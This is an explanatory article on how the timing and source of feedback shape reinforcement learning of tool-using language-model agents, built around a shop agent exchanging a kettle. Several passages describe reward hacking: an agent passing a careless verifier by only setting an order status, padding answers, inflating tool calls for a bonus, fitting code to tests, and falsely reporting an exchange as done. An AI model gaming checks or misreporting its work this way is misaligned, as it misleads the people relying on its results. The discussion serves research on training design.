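# When feedback arrives and where it comes from in training language-model agents

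## What are the timing and the source of feedback in training an agent?

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to search a database, run code, open a web page or change a record. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Feedback includes these scores as well as error messages, written criticism and records of what changed. An error message comes back at once, while a verdict on the finished task may come only after a hundred tool calls. The source of feedback may be a test, a second model, the tool itself or a comparison of two databases. Timing and source strongly affect whether the agent learns the task or only learns to score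 well on it.

### The agent loop

The model writes a message, which may contain reasoning and a tool call. A program outside the model runs the call, and the result joins the text that the model reads before writing its next message. A *step* (many papers say "turn") is one message, with any tool call it makes and the result. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps or time. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is the complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer or state. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents a rollout as an alternating list of observations and actions, (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_T, a_T). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods divide up reward, puts agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 steps, and mentions a software-engineering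 set-up that averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

Take a shop's customer-service agent and a customer who wants to exchange a blue kettle for a red one. Exchanges like this appear in τ²-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and works on a company's database through tools; *SENTINEL* (2026) trains agents on its retail tasks, which include cancellations, exchanges and returns. Suppose that the rollout goes like this:

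| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the customer's account from an email address | The account number |
| 2 | Reads the order | One blue kettle, delivered |
| 3 | Calls a "search variants" tool that does not exist | "Unknown tool" |
| 4 | Looks up the kettle with the shop's real product tool | A red version, in stock |
| 5 | Writes the exchange to the order | A confirmation |

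The agent then tells the customer that the exchange is done, and the rollout ends.

The slip in step 3 is ordinary. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks across many applications, reports agents calling wrong tool names through hallucination or forgetting. An agent can still complete the task after such a slip. In 4,398 rollouts of coding agents, *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 46.6% of failed rollouts and 32.3% of successful ones.

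### From a score to an update

A *verifier* is the program or model that decides whether an attempt, or part of one, is correct. τ²-bench uses a program. As *Divergent Paths* (2026) explains, a rollout succeeds when the final database and the required communications to the customer match a reference specification. The kettle rollout earns a reward of 1 because the order now holds a red kettle and the agent has told the customer. The detour in step 3 does not lower the reward. A reward that the verifier gives once, after the rollout has ended, is called a *terminal reward*.

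*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, boils the procedure down to three moves: generate the whole trajectory, score the outcome, update. For the update, many agent developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The training program samples a group of G rollouts from the same prompt, collects their rewards R_1 to R_G, and gives rollout i the *advantage*

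A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The advantage is a number that determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of what the model wrote. GRPO assigns the same advantage, A_i, to every token the model wrote in rollout i.

If the agent tries the kettle task eight times and succeeds twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. If only one attempt succeeded, it would get +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on prompts where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

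The update divides each token's probability under the new weights by its probability under the old ones. It multiplies that ratio by the advantage, caps the gain once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Tool results stay in the context for the model to read, but the training objective includes only the tokens the model generated, as *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes for multi-step GRPO. The same paper uses a variant that counts each rollout's reward once per step when computing the mean and standard deviation, which gives long rollouts more weight, but all tokens in a rollout still share one advantage.

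In the kettle rollout, the call to the missing tool receives +1.73, and so does the call that wrote the exchange. Deciding how much each step contributed, and so how much reinforcement it should get, is called *credit assignment*. GRPO with a terminal reward does very little of this, because it copies the same advantage to every step. Zhang describes the reverse problem in a failed rollout, where one wrong call at the third step brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it. Copying the advantage can still discourage mistakes. If rollouts that call missing tools fail more often than the others, the average advantage on such calls over many groups is negative. This takes many rollouts, and it works only to the extent that the mistake lowers the chance of success.

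### Three senses of timing

"Early" and "late" feedback can mean three different things. *Production* is the moment the signal is created. *Attachment* is the step, or the whole rollout, whose probability the signal raises or lowers. *Hindsight* is how much of what followed the action was used to create the signal.

In simple cases all three vary together, but they don't have to. The "unknown tool" error appears right after step 3, applies to step 3 and uses no later information. The terminal reward appears after the run, applies to all of it and is based on the final database. But a reviewer, human or machine, can read the whole record the next morning and write that step 3 called a tool that was not on the list. That critique is produced late, applies to a single step and could draw on everything that happened afterwards. A reviewer who receives only step 3 and its result could write the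 same sentence just as late, with almost no hindsight.

| Signal about the kettle rollout | Production | Attachment | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown tool" error | During the run | Step 3 | The call alone |
| Check of the final database | After the run | Whole rollout | The end state, but not the steps that led to it |
| Critique from a reader of the whole record | After the run | Step 3 | All later steps and the outcome |
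| Score from a judge that receives step 3 and its result | After the run | Step 3 | One result |

Actual training systems mix these settings. *Agent World Model* (2026) checks the format of every tool call as the agent makes it. A violation ends the rollout immediately with a reward of −1.0, while a language-model judge assesses the whole task for rollouts that end normally. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sends each action and its result to a judge model on a separate server. The agent does not wait for the verdict and may be several steps further on when it arrives, but the judge sees nothing after that result. In *TRACE* (2026), a frozen model measures how close the record so far brings it to the known correct answer, before and after each tool result, and the difference becomes the credit for that step. This credit uses very little hindsight, since no later step affects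 it, but it depends on the correct answer, which the agent never had.

Attachment depends on the update rule as well as on the signal. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for step scores, in which a process reward model (a model that scores individual steps) rates each step of an output. The method normalises the scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones:

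A_{i,t} = sum of the normalised scores of all steps of rollout i that end at or after token t.

A low score for step 5 therefore also pushes down the tokens of step 1. Conversely, a judgement about one action ends up spread over the entire rollout. *SENTINEL* deducts 0.5 from the reward if the agent changes a customer's data without the authentication that the shop's policy requires, 0.1 for a badly formed tool call, and 0.15 for each consecutive identical call. Each deduction responds to particular actions, but it goes into the reward, and GRPO copies the resulting advantage to every token. Suppose the 0.1 penalty covers the call to the missing tool. Of the eight kettle rollouts, the successful rollout with that call now scores 0.9, the other success scores 1, and the six failures score 0. The advantages of the two successes are 1.61 and 1.85. Training still reinforces the mistaken call,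 only slightly less than without the penalty, and it reinforces the correct exchange in the same rollout less by the same amount.

Hindsight matters because many errors look fine when the agent makes them. If the agent had picked a smaller red kettle in step 4, the product tool would still have returned a valid record, and step 5 would still have returned a valid confirmation. Only a comparison with the customer's request would have exposed the error. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) argues that agents need reinforcement learning on top of imitation of good examples, partly because a wrong early tool call may become visible only many steps later. Even the end of a rollout is an arbitrary cut-off, since a parcel with the wrong kettle would reach the customer days after all scoring had finished.

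### Feedback that the agent reads and feedback that trains it

The "unknown tool" message first has an effect during the run, when the agent reads it and, in step 4, switches to a tool that exists. Reading the message doesn't change the weights, so in a fresh rollout the model is as likely as before to call the missing tool. Feedback changes the weights only when the training program converts it into a reward, a penalty or a target for the model to imitate. The terminal reward goes to the training program, and the agent never reads it.

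An error message can be both something the agent reads and a training signal. *Agent World Model* and *SENTINEL* penalize faulty tool calls, while plain GRPO only leaves the error message in the context for the agent to read. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* describes the resulting mismatch, in which the model can see immediately that a call has failed, but the credit for that call comes from the final answer, possibly several steps later. An error that isn't converted into reward still affects training through what the agent writes next. If the agent recovers well and the rollout succeeds, the update reinforces both the mistaken call and the recovery.

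Wang and colleagues base their method on this double role. They use the term "next-state signal" for whatever follows an action, such as a user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. Its evaluative content shows whether the action was good, and its directive content shows how the action should have been different. A passing test is purely evaluative, but an error trace that points to a particular line of code is also directive. The bare "unknown tool" message has little directive content. It would have had much more if the shop's system had listed the tools that do exist.

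### Provenance, intended behaviour and benchmark artefacts

A signal's *provenance* covers what produced it, from what evidence, and whether the agent could have altered it, so naming the program that issued the signal does not fully describe its source. Zhang similarly proposes a standard card for research on credit assignment, which would list the unit that receives credit, the comparison behind it and the provenance of the evidence for each claim about credit.

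A tool can report success when it has failed to do what was intended. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that operate office software, found that 98–100% of tool calls ran without an interface error. Yet on two demanding tools, none of the 23 regular-expression replacements (edits by text pattern) or 16 format conversions had the intended effect. The server returned "success" even when a pattern matched nothing and the document stayed the same. In the kettle example, the confirmation after step 5 is a report from the tool, and the row in the order table is a record of what happened. The two normally agree, but a training program that rewards the confirmation will give the wrong reward when they don't.

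An agent is supposed to influence its score by doing the task, so its ability to alter the signal becomes a problem when it can change the signal without doing the task. A verifier that reads only the closing message to the customer grades the agent's own account of its work. A verifier that reads the order table also depends on entries the agent made, but the agent can make them only through the shop's tools, and a separate program compares them with the reference.

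*Intended behaviour* is what the people who set the task want done, including the parts that no verifier checks. In the kettle example, the agent should establish who the customer is, exchange the right item for the right replacement, change nothing else, and report truthfully to the customer. A *benchmark artefact* is behaviour that raises the measured score without doing the intended task, and *reward hacking* is obtaining reward through such an artefact. If the shop's verifier checked only that the order's status read "exchanged", an agent could pass by setting the status without choosing a kettle.

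The gap between what is measured and what is intended is often visible in an experiment's design before training begins. One of Wang and colleagues' simulated users is a teaching assistant who wants specific, detailed grading and counts any response under 100 tokens as insufficient. A response could pass that test with padding instead of detail. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, the gap appeared in the results. A bonus for calling tools, given regardless of outcome, raised tool use per step 4.7-fold but produced no lasting change from failure to success across 48 held-out tasks.

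The call to the missing tool is a different kind of fault, because it did not raise the score but happened to be part of a rollout that succeeded. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a similar case from WebShop, a simulated online store, in which an agent took 13 steps to make a successful purchase and clicked again on options it had already selected. Plain GRPO gave the repeated clicks the same credit as the purchase. According to the paper, many rollouts like this one would teach the model that the extra clicks are part of succeeding. Such a habit can develop even with a perfect verifier, so correcting it requires better credit assignment, whereas correcting an artefact requires a better verifier.

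### Five channels of feedback

For the kettle agent, feedback can come through five channels:

- Terminal reward: after the rollout, a verifier compares the final order and the messages to the customer with the reference, and gives one score.
- Step-level critique: a person or a model scores or comments on a single step, for example the choice of replacement in step 4.
- Tool-call failure signal: the tool system returns an error, an exit code or a rejection right after the call, as it did in step 3.
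- State diff: a program lists what changed in the shop's database between two moments, here one kettle swapped and nothing else.
- Regression test: if the task were to repair the shop's exchange software, a test that passed before the agent's change would have to pass after it as well.

The form a channel takes depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues list exit codes and printed output for agents that work in a command-line terminal, visual differences for those that operate a screen, test verdicts and code differences for software engineering, and return values and error traces for tool calls. Developers also combine channels. For their general-purpose agents, Wang and colleagues give each step a reward of o + (r_1 + … + r_m)/m, where o is the outcome of the whole rollout and r_1 to r_m are the judge's verdicts on that step. They then compare steps that have the same position in different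 rollouts, because the situations a terminal agent meets are hard to group by similarity. Under that rule, step 3 of the kettle rollout is compared with the third step of the other seven attempts, even if those attempts were doing something different at that point.

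## What does an agent learn when reward comes only at the end?

Suppose that the shop's agent attempts the kettle exchange four times and that two attempts succeed. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Their standard deviation is also 0.5 by the formula that Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, give for GRPO, and the advantages come out at +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Some programs divide by three instead of four inside the standard deviation. They get ±0.87, and nothing below changes.)

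| Rollout | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Calls the missing "search variants" tool, recovers, and exchanges the kettle for the right red one | 1 | +1 |
| B | Makes the same exchange without a wrong call | 1 | +1 |
| C | Looks up the account, the order and the product correctly, then writes a smaller red kettle to the order | 0 | −1 |
| D | Looks up the account and the order correctly, then tells the customer that the exchange is done without making it | 0 | −1 |

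*PBSD* (2026), which proposes a finer division of credit for search agents, writes out the GRPO update for a rollout of many steps. Without the cap and the drift penalty, it is

update ≈ average over rollouts i of A_i × (sum of ∇ log π(token | everything before it) over all tokens the model wrote in rollout i).

Here π is the probability the model gives a token, and ∇ log π is the weight change that makes the token more likely. A_i is outside the sum, so the call to the missing tool in rollout A gets the same +1 as the exchange itself, and three correct lookups in rollout C get −1 because of the write that followed.

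Adding up the advantages for each action gives a rough idea of what can be learned from a group of four rollouts. All four contain the account lookup, so its advantages cancel. The correct exchange totals +2, while the wrong kettle and the false report total −1 each, so the update changes the probabilities of these three actions in the right direction. But the product lookup, which occurs in A, B and C, totals +1, and so does the call to the missing tool, which occurs only in A. The training program therefore can't use this group to distinguish the necessary lookup from the mistaken call.

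### What averaging corrects and what it leaves alone

More groups would separate the two actions, provided that the bad call lowers the chance of success. Suppose the agent makes the bad call in half of its attempts, and succeeds in 40% of those and 50% of the others. The average success rate is 45%, so attempts with the bad call score 0.05 below average, before dividing by the standard deviation. But each reward is either 0 or 1, which is about 0.5 away from that average. It therefore takes about 200 rollouts of each kind, or 100 groups of four in total, for the gap of ten percentage points to be twice its standard error.

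Now suppose that the agent always recovers, and that it succeeds equally often with and without the slip. The expected advantage of the bad call is then zero, and no number of rollouts will discourage it. Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, prove the general version. They call a state *routine* if every action that the model might take there leaves the same distribution of final rewards, and *critical* if not. In a routine state the advantage has the same average, c, whichever action a the model picks. The expected contribution to the update is therefore

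c × Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = c × ∇ Σ π(a) = c × ∇1 = 0,

where both sums run over the possible actions and the probabilities add up to 1. The undeserved blame in rollout C cancels in the long run for this reason, wherever another correct lookup would have served as well. The same equation protects the harmless slip in rollout A. Given enough data, terminal reward teaches the agent whatever changes the final result, and it exerts no steady pull on anything else.

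### Noise and length

In any real batch the cancellation is incomplete. Each routine step adds random noise with an average of zero to the update, so the noise variance grows in proportion to the number of routine steps, while the signal from the critical steps stays the same. Pernot and Retault therefore look at the *decision density* ρ, the expected number of critical steps divided by the number of all steps. They compare a GRPO-like update with one in which a perfect critic, a model that predicts the final reward from the current state, gives each step its own advantage. The update with the critic has a higher signal-to-noise ratio, by a factor that grows as 1/√ρ. If a task has three critical steps and its length goes from 6 steps to 60, that factor becomes about 3.2 times as large.

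They tested the formula in Diluted Doors, an artificial task in which an agent must pick the right door several times, with routine steps in between where its choice makes no difference. When one step in 51 was critical, the step-level update had a signal-to-noise ratio 17.4 times as high as the GRPO-like update. With no routine steps, it was 2.3 times as high. Learning speed differed much less. The GRPO-like update took about 2.1 times as many training iterations to reach a mean reward of 0.9 when one step in 51 was critical, and the two were equally fast with no routine steps. The experiment used a small transformer, not a language-model agent, and they did not measure ρ for any real agent task. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the step-level update's lead, because a real critic makes errors. Once the variance of those errors exceeds ρ, the lead stops growing.

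Length alone therefore does not determine the amount of this kind of noise, and a long rollout has little of it if most of its decisions affect the outcome. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models on conversations, also shows that variance grows with the number of turns, but only if the average variance per turn does not shrink towards zero. It identifies another source of noise in GRPO, which compares all rollouts with one group average even though, by the fifth turn, one conversation may have reached an agreement and another a refusal. Even so, the relative gap between GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that trains a critic alongside the agent, can grow, stay constant or shrink.

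Small groups of attempts add noise at any episode length. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that, with groups of eight and a prompt the model solves half the time, the largest source of noise is dividing by a standard deviation estimated from only eight rewards.

Agents can still learn long tasks when reward comes only at the end. *EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments with 30 or more steps. By the lower of the paper's two success measures, GRPO reached 81.6%. PPO reached only 38.4%, and the randomness of its choices swung up and down while its reward stagnated. Adding terms to PPO's objective that keep this randomness close to its past average raised its success to 96.8%, still without any reward for single steps. Much of PPO's earlier shortfall therefore came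 from instability in the algorithm rather than a shortage of feedback.

A theoretical result points in the same direction. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed set of rollouts that carry only a total reward, and fit a model that splits each total into rewards for single steps. With H steps per rollout and n rollouts, the error in judging a new policy is at most of the order of

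H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n),

where C measures how well the data cover the actions of the new policy, |R| is the number of candidate reward models and δ is the permitted chance of failure. They conclude that learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in H. For a practitioner those factors can be large. Going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies the bound by about 32, and bringing it back down takes 1,000 times as many rollouts. The bound also becomes useless if the data never contain the actions that lead to success.

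### When every attempt fails

If rollouts A and B had also failed, all four rewards would be 0, and so would every advantage. One attempt may have failed at the first lookup and another at the last write, but, as *TRCA* (2026) notes, terminal outcomes alone cannot rank them. The drift penalty can still move the weights back towards the reference model, but this teaches the agent nothing about the kettle task. A reward for a partly correct database would distinguish the four attempts, but it would also reward incomplete work.

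The problem is worst on hard tasks. If the agent succeeds with probability p, all the rollouts in a group of G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With groups of eight, this happens in 66% of groups at a success rate of 5% and 92% at 1%. Even with groups of 64, it happens more than half the time at 1%. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *bits per sample*, describes the same shortage in terms of information, noting that a model may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to obtain one signal. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit, when success and failure are equally likely, and about 0.29 bits at a success rate of 5%.

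Zhai and Wang counted such groups in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores with up to 30 steps per attempt. Of 100 groups of eight rollouts by a 7-billion-parameter model, 25 failed entirely, 14 succeeded entirely and 61 were mixed. The 39 uniform groups took as much computing time as the others and contributed no gradient. They also weakened the gradient from the mixed groups, because the program averages the loss over all rollouts in the batch, including those with an advantage of zero. To address this, Zhai and Wang stopped a group after ten steps if its attempts had become nearly identical. Training finished 10.7% sooner, and success on 50 unseen tasks rose by an average of 2.5 percentage points over four runs, which is little more than one task.

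The problem persists during training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that the share of uniform groups tended to increase over time, because the model became consistently right on some prompts and consistently wrong on others. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that training checkpoints with a higher share of all-fail problems tended to perform worse. This is a correlation, and a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

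*Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) stores the latest successful rollout for each prompt. When every rollout in a group fails, it replaces one of them with the stored success. The rewards in the group then differ, so the agent can learn again from prompts it once solved but now fails. This doesn't help with tasks the agent has never solved, because there is no successful rollout to store.

### What the trained agents got better at

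The theory so far predicts an agent that learns to reach good endings and stays indifferent to slips it can repair. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tested something close to this. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO and 16 rollouts per task, on four benchmarks:

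- FrozenLake, a grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling through the ice (at most 70 steps);
- DeepCoder-MT, programming problems for which the agent submits a program, reads the test results and revises it (10 steps);
- BFCL-v3, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests tool calls (24 steps);
- InterCode-SQL, database queries (10 steps).

Training also raised success rates when parts of the study were repeated with PPO, with two other 8-billion-parameter models and on command-line tasks. Given up to 128 attempts per task, the trained models solved more tasks at least once than the base models did, so training did more than make the base models' occasional successes frequent.

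Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the individual steps had improved. They collected intermediate states in equal numbers from rollouts of the base model and of the GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B, had each model propose 16 next actions in every state, and averaged the quality of the proposals. They used the two benchmarks where a program can score a single step reliably. For FrozenLake, they computed the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. For DeepCoder-MT, they scored each proposed program by the share of unit tests it passed.

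The trained model had the better average in only 46.8% of the DeepCoder-MT states and 42.8% of the FrozenLake states, but it had the better average in most states after an error. Zhu and colleagues created the errors in FrozenLake by inserting a random move that took the agent further from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT by having a smaller model damage the program so that it passed fewer tests.

| | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
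|---|---|---|
| States in which the trained model's next step was better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, after an inserted error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success from the error state onwards, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |
| Success from the error state onwards, base model | 22.9% | 38.6% |

The BFCL test used tool-call errors that the models had made themselves. Given 191 unfinished rollouts containing such an error, the trained model corrected it in its next action in 41.4% of cases and the base model in 27.2%. This supports the other two results, which relied on inserted errors that the paper describes as only proxies for the errors an agent would make. The trained model was no better than the base model early in a rollout, or even slightly worse, and did better only at later steps.

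The same pattern developed gradually during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the rollout reward rose by 0.331 while the average score of a single step fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues measured the step score at each checkpoint on the same 512 states, with eight proposed actions per state. The states all came from rollouts of the base model, so the trained model had to act in situations it might no longer reach.

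An agent may also get a lower step score while making sound decisions. An agent with ten submissions may use an early one to see what errors the tests report. Its first program then passes fewer tests, even though its plan may be sound. In FrozenLake, the exact values include a discount of 5% per move, which favours short routes, but the terminal reward is the same for short and long routes. In both cases, the step score measures something that training did not reward. The data clearly show that step quality did not improve along with success, but they are weaker evidence that the agent became a worse decision-maker.

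Zhu and colleagues argue that success can rise without better individual steps because training makes the agent more reliable at stringing together actions that are also plausible under the base model. On the command-line tasks, the base model assigned the trained model's single actions nearly the same likelihood as its own, with an average negative log-likelihood of 12.2 against 10.3. Over whole successful rollouts the two models diverged widely, even when the rollouts were of equal length. The comparison between single actions and whole rollouts is imperfect because only the rollout figures include the model's reasoning text.

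### The number of steps allowed

An agent that relies on repair needs enough steps to carry it out. Zhu and colleagues varied the step limit from a quarter of the usual limit to the full amount, and stated it in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved in at least one of eight attempts, with a quarter of the steps and with all of them. BudgetMix is a training variant they propose.

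| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0 → 58.5 | 31.9 → 78.0 | 40.8 → 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8 → 56.8 | 31.5 → 66.5 | 45.5 → 66.8 |
| BFCL-v3 | 4.8 → 37.8 | 3.8 → 45.0 | 10.5 → 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 29.8 → 40.8 | 27.0 → 49.4 | 33.1 → 50.4 |

The GRPO-trained agent beat the base model on every benchmark when allowed the full number of steps, but did worse on all of them when allowed only a quarter as many, trailing by 11 points on DeepCoder-MT. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few steps, but every DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL task can in principle be solved with a single submission, so the short limit alone does not explain the loss. Ordinary training always uses the full limit and gives the same reward to a program that passes on the tenth attempt as to one that passes on the first, as long as the agent finishes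 within the limit.

One remedy is to score each step. On FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues used the exact value of each move as a reward, and the trained model maintained its performance across step limits, particularly the tight ones. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state in different rollouts, also helped the smaller model there. With a quarter of the steps, that model solved 38.4% of the tasks when trained with GiGPO and 28.7% when trained with GRPO. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the benefit was small, at 34.6% against 31.9%, and with all the steps GiGPO did worse than GRPO.

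BFCL has no exact values to use. GiGPO requires different rollouts to pass through the same state, which is common on a small grid but rare in open-ended work. PPO's critic has to learn the values from the same terminal rewards. With a quarter of the steps, the smaller model solved 3.4% of BFCL tasks after GiGPO and 4.2% after PPO, compared with 3.0% for the base model. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, rate each action from 0 to 10 before the agent carried it out, but these ratings did not give consistently good supervision either. The success of the FrozenLake experiment thus depended on knowing the right answer at every square, which is possible in few real tasks.

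BudgetMix keeps the reward at the end but varies the step limit. For each group of rollouts, the training program picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the usual number of steps, and tells the agent what it is. An attempt that runs out of steps gets zero. On the ten-step benchmarks the smallest limit is one step, so the reward in those groups depends on a single submission that the agent can't repair later. Averaged over tasks, models and algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by 7.5 percentage points with a quarter of the steps, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters, and roughly matched it with all of them. The average step score no longer fell during training.

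Only the distribution of limits changed, so this is good evidence that the generous limit had allowed careless early steps. But part of the gain may come from practice at reading the limit in the prompt, which never varies in ordinary training. The success rates also count the best of eight attempts, while an agent serving a customer gets only one.

### The case for terminal reward

One reason to keep the reward at the end, even where developers could score steps, is that a terminal reward does not prescribe a path. In the shop, the verifier can accept any sequence of calls that leaves the right kettle on the order. Training still favours some paths, because GRPO reinforces whichever ones happened to succeed, detours included, and the step limit restricts which detours are possible. Ignoring the path is a fault when the path is part of the task. The final order looks the same if the agent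 never checks who the customer is, so *SENTINEL* deducts points for missing authentication. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early comparison of the two kinds of supervision in mathematics, reports that the main weakness of checking only the final answer is false positives, where a solution reaches the right answer through wrong steps.

Models rewarded only at the end can also find solutions that nobody scripted. In a passage reposted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that models trained on automatically verifiable rewards "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 200 questions, one with GRPO and a yes-or-no reward and the other by imitation of expert search paths. The test included 100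 questions in which the second search depends on what the first one finds. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the base model solved 77 questions at least once, the GRPO model 81 and the imitation model 73.

GRPO solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. Its lead over imitation is firmer, since it solved nine questions that the imitation model missed and missed only one that the imitation model solved. On questions with two independent searches, though, the two were almost level, at 86 and 85. Zhai and colleagues also find that GRPO shifted weight among strategies the base model already had, and that it mostly improved how the agent used what it retrieved, not what it searched for. This fits the arithmetic of the all-fail group, because unscripted solutions can spread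 through training only if the agent already finds them occasionally.

The third argument is that a terminal reward gives the agent no intermediate points to collect. An agent that earns a bonus for every tool call can increase its reward with useless calls, as happened with the bonus in *Screenshots or Tools?*, while under a terminal reward a useless call earns nothing extra. But a useless call isn't penalized either, unless it makes the agent run out of steps, so repeated clicks survived in successful purchases in *TRIAGE*'s web shop. The agent also still has an incentive to exploit the final check, and coding agents, for instance, can fit their work to the tests. Suppose one kettle attempt in eight gets past a careless verifier by only setting the order's status to "exchanged", and the other seven fail without cheating. GRPO then gives every step of the fraudulent attempt an advantage of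 +2.65.

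## Does scoring each step teach better behaviour?

In rollout A of the kettle task, the call to the missing tool was a mistake and the product lookup was necessary, yet GRPO gave both the same advantage. Scoring each step lets training distinguish between them. Researchers first tried this on mathematics, where the steps are the lines of a worked solution.

### Origins in mathematics

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared two kinds of supervision on grade-school math problems. *Outcome supervision* checks only the final answer, while *process supervision* gives feedback on every line of the solution. The two led to similar rates of wrong answers, and outcome supervision needed fewer labels. But the model needed process supervision, or a reward model that imitated it, to get the lines right as well as the answer.

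A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* used harder, competition-style problems. Human annotators labelled about 800,000 steps, and the researchers trained a process reward model on the labels. When choosing one solution per problem from a large pool, this model picked a correct one for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained using only final answers. Both reward models only chose among finished solutions and were not used to train the model that wrote them.

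In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek, the Chinese company that introduced GRPO, said it had given up on process reward models. It found that steps in general reasoning have no clear definition, and that it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct because automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling does not scale. Using a learned judge also makes reward hacking more likely, and retraining it in response takes computing power and complicates the training process. DeepSeek still considered process reward models useful for ranking finished answers.

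Agents remove the problem of defining a step. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRO-CUA* that work on a computer screen comes in natural units, such as a click or a typed entry. Accurate step scores could also help agents a lot. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had human experts label every step of 1,000 agent rollouts as correct, neutral or incorrect. On tasks from τ²-Bench, 47.3% of the steps in failed rollouts were correct, and 8.0% of the steps in successful rollouts were incorrect. Plain GRPO discourages those correct steps and reinforces those incorrect ones. DeepSeek's other two objections, unreliable judgement and reward hacking, apply to agents as much as to mathematics.

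### Ways to score an agent's step

The simplest method compares the agent's action with one that is known to be right. For agents that operate websites, He and colleagues write this reward as

r = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × (type × text × place).

The format term is 1 if a program can parse the agent's output. The three terms in brackets are also 1 or 0, depending on whether the action is of the same type as the reference (a click, for instance), whether any typed text shares enough words with the reference text, and whether the click lands inside the right element on the page. If any of the three is 0, the whole bracket is 0. *Klear-AgentForge* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule and gives a reward of 1 only if the tool's name, all parameters and every data field match the reference. It uses this reward for prompts with a single known sequence of calls, alongside training on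 a terminal reward.

A judge can score a step without a reference action. In PRO-CUA, the agent first works on live websites, and the training program stores the situations it encounters, including those from attempts that end in a wrong answer. For each stored situation, the agent proposes a group of candidate actions. The program marks each action's target on the screenshot and sends the marked screenshot to a process reward model, together with the task and the earlier actions. Because the candidate actions are not carried out, the model has to predict what each one would do in order to judge it correct or incorrect. GRPO then normalises these verdicts within the group, as it otherwise does with the rewards of whole rollouts.

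Every candidate action starts from the same situation, so differences earlier or later in the rollout no longer affect the comparison. Suppose the kettle agent has just read the order and proposes eight next actions. Five use the real product tool and three call the missing one. If the judge scores all eight correctly, each call to the real tool receives +0.77 and each call to the missing one receives −1.29. This single group is enough to push the agent towards the real tool, whereas with terminal reward it took about 100 groups of four to detect even a slip that lowered the success rate by ten percentage points.

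Fixed rules can replace the judge where a program can recognise a useful step. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that may search Wikipedia once before answering a question. The search step earns 0.2 if the call runs without an error, and another 0.5 if an accepted answer appears anywhere in the results. The final step earns 0.5 if it contains an accepted answer, another 1.0 for an exact match, and up to 0.4 for correct formatting.

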